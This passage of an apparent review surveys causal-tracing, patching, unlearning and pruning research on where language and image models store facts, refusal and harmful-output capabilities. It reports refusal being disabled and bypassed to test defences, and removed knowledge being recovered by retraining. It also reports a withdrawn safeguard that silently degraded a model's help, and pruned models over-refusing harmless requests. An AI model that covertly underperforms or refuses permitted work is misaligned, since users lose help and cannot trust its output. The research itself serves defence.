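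Hase et al. (2023) concluded that tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact while it computes an answer, but that the best place to edit the model to change that answer could be somewhere else. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to, so an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. They still see some value in tracing, since it pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

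The experiments covered short factual prompts and edits to weights. The best places to change activations may match the locations found by tracing more closely. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compared patching with steering on simple word tasks, such as forming a plural or a past tense. The layers where patching best recovered the answer overlapped substantially with those where steering worked best, for example layers 14 to 22 in a Mistral model.

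### Whether localisation makes removal more lasting

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, reply that localisation can help if it finds the MLP layers that add a fact to the model's internal representation of the subject. They argue that causal tracing, which ranks components by their effect on the output, favours components that extract the fact and put it into the form of an answer, so an edit there may hide the fact while earlier layers still supply it. For athletes and their sports, they found the layers that add the fact by training probes on every layer and choosing those where accuracy rose sharply. For other facts, they used path patching.

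The researchers then fine-tuned only the chosen components of three models, each with between 7 and 9 billion weights, to associate 16 or 64 athletes with a wrong sport. The lookup, tracing and random selections all contained the same number of weights. When the researchers asked about the sports in multiple-choice questions, only the edits to the lookup layers carried over meaningfully.

They also tried to undo the edits by retraining each model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and testing it on the other half. The retraining data did not contain the tested answers, so any that the model recovered had probably remained in it after the edit. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Probes could also still detect the original sport in early layers with nearly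 100% accuracy after tracing-guided edits.

This is good evidence that tracing the output can lead to a shallow edit, but the relearning comparison rests on one task. In the other tasks, relearning was so easy or so hard under every method that the methods could not be compared. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player at once, or of every player of another sport, most edit locations performed about equally well.

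This debate is hard to settle because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LACUNA* by choosing the location in advance. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion weights on personal details of invented people, allowing each group's details to change only a random 5% of the eligible weights. Current unlearning methods suppressed the details in the output, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. When Boglioni and colleagues applied a simple method to the correct weights, it erased the details and resisted those attacks.

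Accurate localisation can make removal more robust, at least when the information is confined to a small set of weights. Ordinary training does not ensure that it is. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, describes a controlled experiment in which changing randomly selected regions worked just as well as changing the located ones. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), which restricts its changes to 1% of a model's weights, claims only that a removed capability became harder to recover with the fine-tuning attack it tested.

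These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. There may be many places where an intervention can change a model's answers, but far fewer where it can remove the underlying knowledge.

### Readable but unused, and used but hard to read

Tracing at least tests whether a state affects the output, which probing does not do, and the two methods can disagree in both directions. Huang and Chang (2025) showed this in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* using a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and processes each as a token. The model takes its answer from an extra summary token that collects information from the whole picture. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer model to count up to ten squares and rectangles, which it did without error.

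In the main experiment, one picture contained a square and a rectangle, and a second contained only the square. The researchers copied the square's token from the two-object run into the one-object run. Although the square was in both pictures, patching its token in the middle layers changed the model's answer from one to two, and the reverse patch changed it from two to one. The square's token evidently carried information about the rest of the picture, although probes could not recover the count accurately from object tokens at that depth. In the last layers, probes recovered the count from object tokens with more than 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens no longer affected the answer.

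Probes could also read the count from the summary token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching the token changed the answer only in the last layers. Huang and Chang suggest that the token was still receiving new information from the object tokens between those layers. A detector could use a state like this, but later layers could overwrite any change made to it.

The evidence that some states are readable but unused is stronger than the evidence that others are used but unreadable. The probe had to identify the exact count out of ten possibilities, while the patch only had to change the model's count from one to two, and rough information might be enough for that. In a picture with three objects, restoring the rectangle's token raised the count from one to two but never to three, which fits this explanation. The general pattern held in 20 pairs of pictures, but all the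 tests used one small model and artificial data.

*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) found a related gap in language-model agents deciding whether to act or ask the user first. In all five model families tested, a probe could predict the decision at much earlier layers than those where changing the same direction altered it. The probe already did well at the first layer because the content of the prompt was enough to predict the decision. A probe for violence in an image generator could succeed for the same reason.

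### Effects through a dormant pathway

Researchers often patch a single direction within an activation, since one concept may occupy only a small part of it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can have the expected effect through a pathway the model does not normally use.

Their smallest example is a network that copies a number *x* to its output through three internal units:

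units: h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The number reaches the output through h₃. The unit h₁ also contains the number but is not connected to the output. The unit h₂ could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose the network is processing 1, so its units are (1, 0, 1). A researcher takes a run on 5, where the units are (5, 0, 5), and patches in its value along only the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The two runs differ along this direction because h₁ differs, and the patch spreads the difference over both units. The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to have transferred the number, even though h₃, which normally carries it, still holds 1. Copying h₁ and h₂ in full would give (5, 0, 1) and leave the output at 1.

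Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on sentences about John and Mary. They used optimisation to search for a direction that carries the order of the names, once in the MLP of layer 8 and once in the residual stream after it. The table shows the percentage of the logit difference between the right and wrong names that each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model on average preferred the wrong name.

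| Where they patched | Direction found by the search | Same direction without its disconnected part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP of layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The residual stream direction passes both comparisons, but the MLP direction fails them because most of its effect depends on a part of it that cannot influence the output by itself, and patching the entire MLP slightly favours the correct name.

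This could also explain Hase and colleagues' result. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention on one direction of this kind. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stores the fact. Makelov and colleagues do not see this as a flaw in the edit, since an edit is meant to change the model, but its success does not show that the layer stored the fact.

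Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as a normal feature of how networks distribute information. Their best argument uses the three-unit network. The direction of h₃ alone, which everyone agrees is correct, also has a disconnected part in the mathematical sense. Removing that part cuts the effect of the patch by 80%, giving an output of 1.8 instead of 5 in the example, so the test would reject the correct direction.

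Wu and colleagues report that the MLP direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find any structure. In the experiments on facts, the search used the same pair of facts for training and testing, so the direction probably would not work for other pairs.

The 80% argument shows that removing the disconnected part is not a reliable test on its own, but the comparison with the whole MLP does not depend on that test. Makelov and colleagues also found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Random weights cannot have learned anything about names, so this is evidence against the possibility that the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel. A patch of this kind might still suppress harmful output, but it would add an opposing signal and leave the original cause in place, like the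 1 in h₃.

### When other components compensate

Disabling the right component may also achieve less than expected, because later layers can compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using values from unrelated prompts. When they did this to middle layers, later layers restored most of the drop in the leading answer's logit. Some of the recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before, and the rest came from late MLP layers that normally lower that logit but now lowered it less. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also found the effect for single attention heads on ordinary text, though it was noisy and its size varied between heads.

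Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing steps in to make repairs. On a true-or-false task in four language models, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. Many later components already opposed them in the intact model, like a counterweight on a crane. When the researchers weakened the main signal, this opposition weakened in proportion:

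contribution of a later component = baseline + slope × strength of the main signal

A counterweight has a negative slope. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the results at strengths in between reasonably well. The study covers only one task with a one-word answer, so it is unclear whether the same holds for long texts, let alone pictures.

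Setting a neuron to zero is a crude way to disable it. If a neuron has the value 3 for true statements and 1 for false ones, its neutral value is 2. Setting it to zero pushes it past "false", to twice the normal distance from neutral, rather than removing the signal. A researcher who zeroes a "violence" neuron may likewise be injecting a strong opposite signal without knowing it.

### Checks for a safety claim

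Anyone who claims to have located a harmful state, and proposes to change it as a defence, needs a random control, which applies the same intervention at randomly chosen places. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show how easily this control can mislead. They repeated an experiment in which probes had picked 16 of a language model's 1,024 attention heads as the location of truthfulness. Adding a simple steering vector at those heads made answers more truthful, while doing so at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, which looked like strong evidence that the probes had found the right location.

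Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. The random sets now often did as well as the chosen one, and both came close to the result of training with no restriction on heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own. The simple vector had probably favoured the chosen heads because it came from the same activations as the probes. A fair control must therefore use the best intervention for each location. The experiment shows that successful edits are poor evidence that truthfulness has a location. It doesn't prove that truthfulness has none, because trained edits can add behaviour that was not there before.

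Supporting the claim also requires both a restoring and a disrupting patch, though passing both tests does not prove it. The misleading patch in the three-unit network would pass both, because it works for any pair of numbers, whichever one is patched into the other. A researcher who patches a single direction in activation space should therefore also patch the whole component.

Finally, the proposed location has to be compared directly with others, on new prompts and with the same measures of harm and collateral damage. A small trial may be the best guide to which locations to include. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) tried to predict where steering a language model would work and found that localisation added little, while the response to a weak version of the intervention was by far the best predictor. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found that only a few layers were useful and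 that these differed between models, so a location found in one generator needs to be tested again in the next. Steering that left a chosen set of abilities intact could still damage others, such as arithmetic. Two locations that suppress harm equally well may therefore differ in which abilities they damage, and the comparison will show this only if it tests those abilities.

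## What language models use to produce harmful responses, and what happens when it is removed

A language model gives dangerous instructions when it fails to refuse a request and is able to write the answer. Different parts of the network could be responsible for refusing and for writing. A neuron that matters for refusal may contribute little to the harmful text, and removing that neuron could make the model more dangerous. Researchers have looked for these parts among neurons, individual weights and directions in activation space.

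Many of these studies compare a model before and after safety training. Developers usually fine-tune a new language model on example conversations and then apply preference training, in which it learns from pairs of answers which one people prefer. One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises this quantity for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β × (log-ratio of the preferred answer − log-ratio of the rejected answer))

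An answer's log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model in training to its probability under the original model. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, so the model can reduce the loss without losing the ability to write the rejected answer. Researchers call a model aligned after this training.

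### Toxic language that training leaves in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined what DPO changes inside GPT-2 medium when it makes the model's language less toxic. They started from the fact that an MLP layer's output is a sum over its neurons:

MLP output = sum of (neuron's activation × neuron's value vector)

Each neuron has a value vector made of weights, and its activation determines how much of that vector it adds to the residual stream. Researchers trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and picked the 128 value vectors closest to the probe's direction. Several of these vectors raise the probability of insults and obscenities. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the original model had an average toxicity score of 0.453. Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer's state lowered the score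 to 0.305.

DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 while hardly changing the weights. Every part of the trained model, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original, where 1 means an identical direction. Many small changes across the layers together moved the residual stream away from the states that activate the toxic neurons, so those neurons became less active. Lee and colleagues conclude that training bypasses the toxic capability without removing it, and they supported this by bringing the toxic behaviour back. They reached the same conclusion for Llama2-7b, a model with 7 billion weights.

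*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that Lee co-authored, corrects part of this account. The team applied DPO to four models, then copied the average activations of 256 toxic neurons from each trained model into its original version. This reproduced only 2.5% of DPO's effect in Gemma-2-2B and 24% in GPT-2 medium, with the other two models in between. The rest of the effect came from small shifts in neurons throughout the MLP layers. After training, slightly more than half of all neurons pushed less in the toxic direction and the others pushed more, so the drop in toxicity was the net effect of these opposing changes.

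When the researchers patched all the neurons that pushed less toward toxicity after DPO, toxicity fell to 0.278 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.241 under DPO itself, and to 0.138 in Mistral-7B, compared with 0.191. This supports their explanation, but the set contains over half of the MLP neurons, so it barely narrows down where the effect occurs. The correction rules out the idea that a few neurons explain the effect, but the finding that training bypasses toxicity still holds, since the value vectors barely changed in these models either.

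Yang and colleagues used their explanation to build a method that adjusts neurons during generation based on the direction of their value vectors, without further training. In Llama-3.1-8B, one setting matched DPO's toxicity score and harmed the prediction of ordinary text less than DPO did. However, the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped less with the real ones, scoring 0.196 compared with 0.221 after DPO.

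### Neurons copied from an aligned model

Offensive language is only one kind of harm, and a single next word often reveals little about whether a long response is dangerous. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, therefore extended activation patching to whole responses. Their procedure uses an aligned and an unaligned version of the same model:

1. Run the aligned model on the text so far and store the activations of the chosen neurons.
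2. Run the unaligned model on the same text with those activations copied in.
3. Append the token that the patched model predicts, and repeat until the response ends.

To choose the neurons, the researchers ranked them by how much their activations differed between the two versions over the tokens of a response. They used Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models, each with about 7 billion weights. They report that copying about 20,000 neurons, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total, recovered more than 90% of the aligned model's safety. Copying the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect.

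The 90% figure appears to compare raw scores, which makes the recovery look more uniform than it was. Chen and colleagues scored responses with a model that gives safer text lower scores. In Gemma, patching lowered the score from −8.2 to −12.6, compared with −13.6 for the aligned version. The patched score is 93% of the aligned one, but patching closed only 81% of the gap between the unpatched and aligned versions. Measured by the share of the gap closed, the recovery was 97% in Mistral and just over 100% in Llama 2. On HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests, it was between 71% and 82%, so the effect carried over to new requests but was weaker.

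The random control is also a weaker test than it seems. Chen and colleagues had picked the neurons that differed most between the two versions, so random neurons differed less and copying them was bound to change less. The control shows that the changes from training are concentrated, but not that the chosen neurons deal specifically with safety. Many of them also mattered for helpfulness. When the researchers gave the shared neurons the activations of a model trained to be helpful, safety got worse, and when they used the activations of a model trained to be safe, helpfulness got worse. Altering these neurons to reduce harm will therefore probably make the model somewhat less useful.

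The procedure makes little sense as a defence, because anyone who has the aligned model can use that model directly. Chen and colleagues suggest a more practical use, in which a classifier uses the safety neurons' activations to predict, before the response begins, whether it will be harmful. That only requires the neurons to carry information about harm. The experiment shows which activations from another model can stop the unaligned model from writing a harmful answer, but not what the unaligned model uses to write one.

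### Whether text and images share the same neurons

Newer research has tested neurons one at a time, with better controls. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the neurons behind the refusal of a harmful written request also support refusal when the harm is in a picture. They studied ten vision-language models (which take text and images as input and produce text) with between 2 and 32 billion weights each.

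They first used a probe to narrow about a million candidate neurons to around 2,000 per model. They trained the probe to distinguish harmful requests that the model had refused from safe requests that it had answered, so that it would learn from the model's behaviour rather than merely recognise words such as "weapon". They then replaced each remaining neuron's activation with its average over safe prompts, to test what the model would have done if that neuron had responded as it does to a safe request.

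Li and colleagues also ran the same test on 300 control neurons from outside the candidate pool and expressed each candidate's effect relative to theirs:

standardised effect = (candidate's average effect − controls' average effect) ÷ controls' standard deviation

The effect is the average drop, across 250 harmful requests, in the probability that the response opens with a refusal. A candidate counted as a safety neuron if its effect was statistically significant after correcting for the number of candidates tested, and if the probe and the patch gave the same direction for it.

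Because other neurons can compensate for a disabled one, the researchers then held the confirmed neurons at their safe averages and repeated the search twice. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. Across the ten models, the first round found only 38% to 78% of the final set.

For text, the method found between 48 and 130 neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total on average. Patching them all reduced refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points on requests similar to those used in the search and by 2 to 21 points on a different set. For images, it found between zero and nine neurons per model, although the search covered an additional part of each layer. Patching these neurons reduced refusals for similar images, but the effect on new images was below four points in seven of the eight models that had any.

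The text neurons also affected how the models responded to harmful images. When Li and colleagues combined a harmful image with a neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown, patching the text neurons lowered refusals by about 20 points on average. Patching the image neurons changed refusals by between −6.9 and +24 points. The models therefore seem to depend on the text neurons for much of their response to harmful images, and the search found no comparable set of neurons for images.

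It is somewhat unclear what the text neurons do, because in some models patching them removed stock phrases such as "I cannot" much more than it removed the refusals themselves. The image results depend heavily on one collection, which supplied 82.5% of the harmful pictures. Two models had no image neurons. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused so few of the harmful pictures that there was hardly any behaviour to locate. Gemma-4-31B refused over 90% of them, yet none of its neurons passed the test, so it is much better evidence that refusal can lack a compact location.

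These neurons help a model refuse, so removing them would make harmful responses more likely. For a generator that turns prompts straight into pictures, it is more relevant to ask what produces harmful content when nothing blocks it.

### Removing the weights that support harmful answers

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual weights that a model needs to write a harmful answer. They set those weights to zero (pruning) and measured what the model could still do. Their main tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion weights.

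The method needs examples of the harmful behaviour, so the researchers collected harmful answers from a version of each model that no longer refused. They then gave every weight a score, averaged over 412 pairs of requests and answers:

score = weight × gradient of the loss with respect to that weight

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the harmful answer, so a higher loss means a less likely answer. The estimate works as in attribution patching: setting a weight to zero changes it by minus its own value, so the loss changes by roughly minus the score. If a weight of 0.5 had a gradient of −0.02, its score would be −0.01, and removing it would raise the loss by about 0.01, making the harmful answer slightly less likely. A negative score therefore means that a weight helps produce the harmful answer. Orgad and colleagues did not remove weights with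 positive scores, which make such answers less likely.

Many of the weights that help with harmful answers presumably help with all answers, for instance by keeping the grammar right. The researchers therefore scored the weights again on 412 harmless instructions and answers. Here they ignored the sign, because they wanted to protect every weight with a large influence in either direction. They then subtracted one set from the other:

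pruned weights = top fraction *q* for harmful answers − top fraction *p* for harmless answers

They chose *p* and *q* by trying different values on separate requests and checking both the harmfulness of the answers and the model's accuracy on trivia questions. The final set contained about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion.

The researchers tested the pruned models on requests from another dataset, together with several known ways of getting past refusal. A classifier scored each response from 0 to 1 for how willing and specific it was, so a vague answer scored low even if the model had not refused. Pruning lowered the scores in all three models but did not eliminate harmful answers. In the hardest condition, where refusal no longer blocked answers, Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and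 0.46. Under five other kinds of attack, the reduction ranged from 32% to more than 99%.

Two controls support the claim that these particular weights matter. Pruning random weights, with the same number and similar sizes in each part of the network, changed neither harmfulness nor general ability. Pruning the next-ranked weights on the list reduced harmfulness by less, so the ranking is informative. A third experiment tested whether the method could isolate any ability. When Orgad and colleagues used it on factual knowledge, accuracy and harmful output declined together, and they found no way to remove one while keeping the other. The method therefore does not isolate every ability it targets.

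### One mechanism for many kinds of harm

The researchers next used examples from one category of harm to identify weights, pruned them, and tested the model on another category. For each pair of categories, they removed examples that belonged to both, such as malware that steals personal data. Pruning the weights for malware also substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, and most other pairs showed similar transfer. The weights for different harms overlapped considerably with each other but hardly at all with those for trivia questions.

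Malware and hate speech have little in common as subjects, so these shared weights are unlikely to store knowledge about either. They may instead help the model answer requests it has learned to refuse. A comparison of models before and after safety training fits this reading. Orgad and colleagues measured how much pruning could reduce harmfulness without lowering accuracy on trivia questions by more than five percentage points. Pruning reduced harmfulness by 92.2% in the aligned version of Llama-3.1-8B and by 47.5% in the version without alignment training. Some of the reduction in the aligned version came from more frequent refusals, but it was still 82.3% with refusal disabled.

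OLMo-3-7B's developers have released versions from successive stages of training, so the effect of pruning can be compared across them. With refusal disabled and accuracy allowed to fall by up to ten points, pruning reduced harmfulness by 38.5% in the version fine-tuned on example answers, 94.1% in the version after DPO and 95.6% in the version after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Alignment training seems to make harmful answers depend on a smaller and more separable set of weights, which Orgad and colleagues call mechanistic compression.

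The two larger Qwen models fit this account less well, since pruning worked about as well before alignment training as after it. These early versions already refused 40% to 48% of harmful requests, perhaps because their training data included examples of refusal. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody has varied alignment training alone, so other additional training could explain part of the difference. Size also matters, since they could not separate harmful answers from general ability in the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, and could do so in the one with 7 billion only with a considerable loss of general ability.

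If the explanation is right, the result may not apply to generators that have never learned to refuse. The unaligned Llama model would then be the better comparison for them, and pruning worked much less well on it.

Harmful behaviour in language models has more than one source. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad advice, such as dangerous medical recommendations, can make its answers worse on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues found a small set of weights for this effect, different from the set for harmful answers. Pruning the weights for emergent misalignment before fine-tuning reduced the spread to other subjects, though the model still learned the narrow bad advice. Pruning the weights for harmful answers reduced the spread only occasionally.

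### Producing harm and recognising it

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether a pruned model still understood what it could no longer produce. They asked each model to say whether a request was harmful and to explain why. The pruned models at first refused nearly all requests for an explanation, so the researchers had to get past these refusals before measuring anything. The table shows results for the two models in that comparison.

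| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before → after pruning | Qwen2.5-14B, before → after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Harmful requests recognised as harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests recognised as harmless | 98% → 68% | 100% → 88% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |

On these requests, the models lost almost all of their ability to produce harmful answers but kept most of their ability to recognise and explain harm. This matters for moderation, which requires a model that understands harm without producing it. The third row shows a considerable loss, though the researchers describe the other abilities as largely preserved. The pruned Llama model labelled almost a third of harmless requests as harmful, so it would make a poor moderator.

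Ordinary users would notice the same excessive caution. Financial advice is a good test because models learn to refuse some of it, such as strategies for insider trading. On harmless financial questions, pruning raised the Llama model's refusal rate from 2.3% to 70.1%. The smaller Qwen model still answered 93.3% of them at length but began 73% of its responses with an apology. Most general benchmark scores changed little, and the largest drop was in instruction following, so a developer who checked only those benchmarks could miss the damage.

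Pruning did not erase the underlying knowledge. When Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned models on a small set of harmful examples, the models regained much, but not all, of their ability to write harmful answers. Some of the new answers had the form of harmful instructions without any usable detail. The automatic classifier often scored these almost as high as the originals, while a second evaluation, which rated how useful an answer would be to a malicious person, scored them lower. Other studies of removal can therefore overstate how much of the harmful ability has returned if they rely on a classifier that responds to form.

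Orgad and colleagues state that their evidence establishes "necessity but not sufficiency". If only the identified weights are kept and all the others are set to zero, the model stops working, because writing a harmful answer also requires the general ability to write. The identified weights are necessary only for the full ability to produce harmful answers, since the pruned Llama model still reached about half its original score in the hardest test. The researchers say that the results "provide insight rather than a deployable defense", and that practical use would require tests on larger models and a solution to the damage to neighbouring subjects.

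### Conflicting evidence about layers

These weights are spread across many layers. Orgad and colleagues pruned only those within a limited range of layers and checked whether this worked as well as pruning them all. In Llama, the smallest successful range covered 16 of the 32 layers. In the Qwen models, they found no successful range covering half the layers.

Two other studies point to more specific depths, but they measured different things. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, used minimal pairs such as "Write a tutorial on how to make a book" and the same sentence with "bomb". They copied activations from the harmless run into the harmful one, in six models with between 1 and 7 billion weights, and measured:

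indirect effect = distance between harmful and harmless outputs − distance between patched and harmless outputs

The distance is the sum of the differences in probability over all possible next tokens. The effect came mainly from the MLPs. It was strongest in late layers, close to zero in middle layers, and negative in the last layer. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that harmful generation arises late in the network.

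That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. "Book" and "bomb" are followed by different words regardless of harm, so a late patch, which acts close to the output, may change word choice rather than anything specific to harm. The results are also hard to reconcile with the described method, which replaces all hidden states in a layer. If that means the full residual stream at every position, all later computation would match the harmless run, and every layer would show the same complete effect. The near-zero and negative values suggest that the patch replaced something narrower. When Ganguli and Moraffah used the late layers for a steering defence, protection improved by only about 4%.

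Zhao, Li and Sun's *SoK*, a causal analysis of language-model security, places the components that affect safety much earlier, in layers 2 to 12, and estimates that they include 1% to 2% of neurons. This paper is separate from the unlearning survey with the same short title. Its findings need not contradict the others, because a model could detect a dangerous request in its early layers, use weights throughout the network to write the answer, and select the next word near the end. But a researcher who wants to suppress harmful content cannot assume that the layer identified in a study of refusal, or in one that measured only the next word, is the right place to intervene.

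### Directions

Research cited by Orgad and colleagues has linked refusal to one direction, or a small number of them, in a model's activations. Harmful images may involve many more. In the four vision-language models where Li and colleagues could measure it, the effect of removing directions related to harmful images kept growing as they increased the number from 5 to 50. Visual information in general may need more directions, and the researchers say their experiments cannot rule this out. If harmful images also involve many directions in image-generating models, a single steering vector may capture only part of what makes an image harmful.

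### Use in released models

Anthropic briefly announced an intervention of this type in a commercial model, although it did not target harmful content. When the company released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its documentation described a safeguard for requests about developing frontier language models, covering subjects such as training infrastructure and AI chip design. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the company's reason, that recent models can accelerate their own development. The safeguard would make the model less effective without telling the user, through methods that included steering vectors and changes to the prompt.

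According to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic withdrew this version within 48 hours after strong criticism. Such requests now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users can see the switch. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the original text described an initial version of the safeguards. The episode shows that a large developer considered steering practical enough for a released product. It also points to a problem unrelated to accuracy, which is that users can see a refusal but may mistake a steered model's output for its best effort.

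The company Guide Labs presents suppression as an intended feature of its language model Steerling-8B. Its paper *Alignment Without Retraining* describes tracing an unwanted response, such as a stranger's private phone number, to the concept responsible and suppressing that concept while the model runs. The company offers this as a replacement for collecting new examples and retraining. The method requires a model designed from the start with identifiable concepts, whereas researchers studying Llama and Qwen had to search for the relevant parts in models not designed this way.

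## Where image generators form a concept

Researchers first used causal tracing on image generators to locate ordinary visual content, such as a dog on a beach or the style of Monet, and only later included nudity or violence. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) traced Stable Diffusion, which combines a U-Net with a CLIP text encoder. They used much the same procedure that Meng and colleagues had used to trace facts in language models.

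### Tracing the U-Net and the text encoder

For a caption such as "A dog in the style of Van Gogh", the researchers added random noise to the vectors for "Van Gogh", then restored one layer at a time to its values from the run without noise. They restored the layer at every denoising step, so the results show which layers matter over the whole generation, but not at which steps.

The team measured the indirect effect with the CLIP-Score. CLIP represents pictures and captions as vectors in the same space, and the score is the similarity between the two vectors.

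The damaged picture is the same for every layer, so the researchers compared layers by the score of the restored picture. They called a layer causal if this score passed a threshold. To choose the threshold, they asked people whether restored pictures matched their captions, using ten prompts for each kind of content.

Many of the U-Net's 70 layers passed, especially in the half that scales the image back up, but which layers passed depended on the kind of content. The first self-attention layer could restore style but not objects, colours or actions. A cross-attention layer in the middle of the network could restore only actions. To the researchers' surprise, the other cross-attention layers mattered little, even though the prompt enters the U-Net through cross-attention.

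The procedure itself may explain this. When one cross-attention layer gets back its intact values, all the others still feed in the damaged caption, whereas copying a self-attention or convolutional layer can carry over parts of the picture that the intact run has already formed. In a further test, the researchers damaged the vectors of the entire caption, and restoring certain layers still brought back something close to the original picture. Those layers evidently contained the picture's content, but the model may have computed it elsewhere.

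In the 12-block text encoder, the team found a single causal state for all four kinds of content, the output of the first self-attention layer at the subject's last token. Because this layer is the first to process the words, the result is better evidence of where the model processes a concept in the prompt than of where it generates that concept in the image.

A single location is convenient for editing. The team's editing method, Diff-QuickFix, changes only the output matrix *W* of that attention layer. It takes pairs of captions, one with the unwanted concept and one to replace it, and finds the matrix that minimises:

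sum over pairs of |W × input from the old caption − original output for the replacement|² + λ × |W − original W|²

The first term makes the layer treat the old caption like the replacement. The second keeps the matrix close to its original values, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. A single formula gives the best matrix without training, so an edit takes less than a second. Removing ten styles or objects at once gave CLIP-Scores similar to those from removing one.

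Basu and colleagues then applied the same edit to each of the encoder's other self-attention layers, and none of those edits had the intended effect. Unlike in Hase and colleagues' experiments with language models, tracing had identified the layer where the edit worked. However, Basu and colleagues used the same editing formula for every layer, and other layers might respond to an edit designed for them.

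In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found the single state in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 but not in SD-XL or DeepFloyd. SD-XL combines two CLIP-type text encoders, and DeepFloyd uses T5. The researchers conclude that a single state arises only when a model relies on one CLIP encoder alone. Their results fit this explanation, but they include only two exceptions, so some other difference between the models could be responsible.

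The U-Net results also varied by model. About 5% of SD-XL's layers could restore the content, but no single layer in DeepFloyd had a strong effect, which can happen when a picture depends on several layers together.

### Giving a few layers a different prompt

To find locations in all of these models, Basu and colleagues developed LocoGen, which gives a different prompt to a few cross-attention layers while the rest of the U-Net receives the original one. For example, most layers receive "A house in the style of Van Gogh" and two or three receive "A house in the style of a painting". If Van Gogh's style disappears, the model needs those layers to get the style from the prompt into the picture. The search works as follows:

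1. Choose a number of layers, *m*, and list every group of *m* adjacent cross-attention layers.
2. For each group, generate pictures from a set of prompts while that group receives the altered prompts.
3. For styles and objects, choose the group whose pictures match the original prompts least. For facts, such as who the British monarch is, choose the group whose pictures best match the updated prompts.
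4. Use the smallest *m* for which some group passes a threshold.

Like causal tracing, LocoGen measures an indirect effect by Vig and colleagues' definitions, because only an intermediate state changes and the prompt stays the same for the rest of the network. Its developers say that it measures a direct effect and that causal tracing measures an indirect one. A more useful distinction is that causal tracing uses restoring patches and LocoGen uses disrupting ones.

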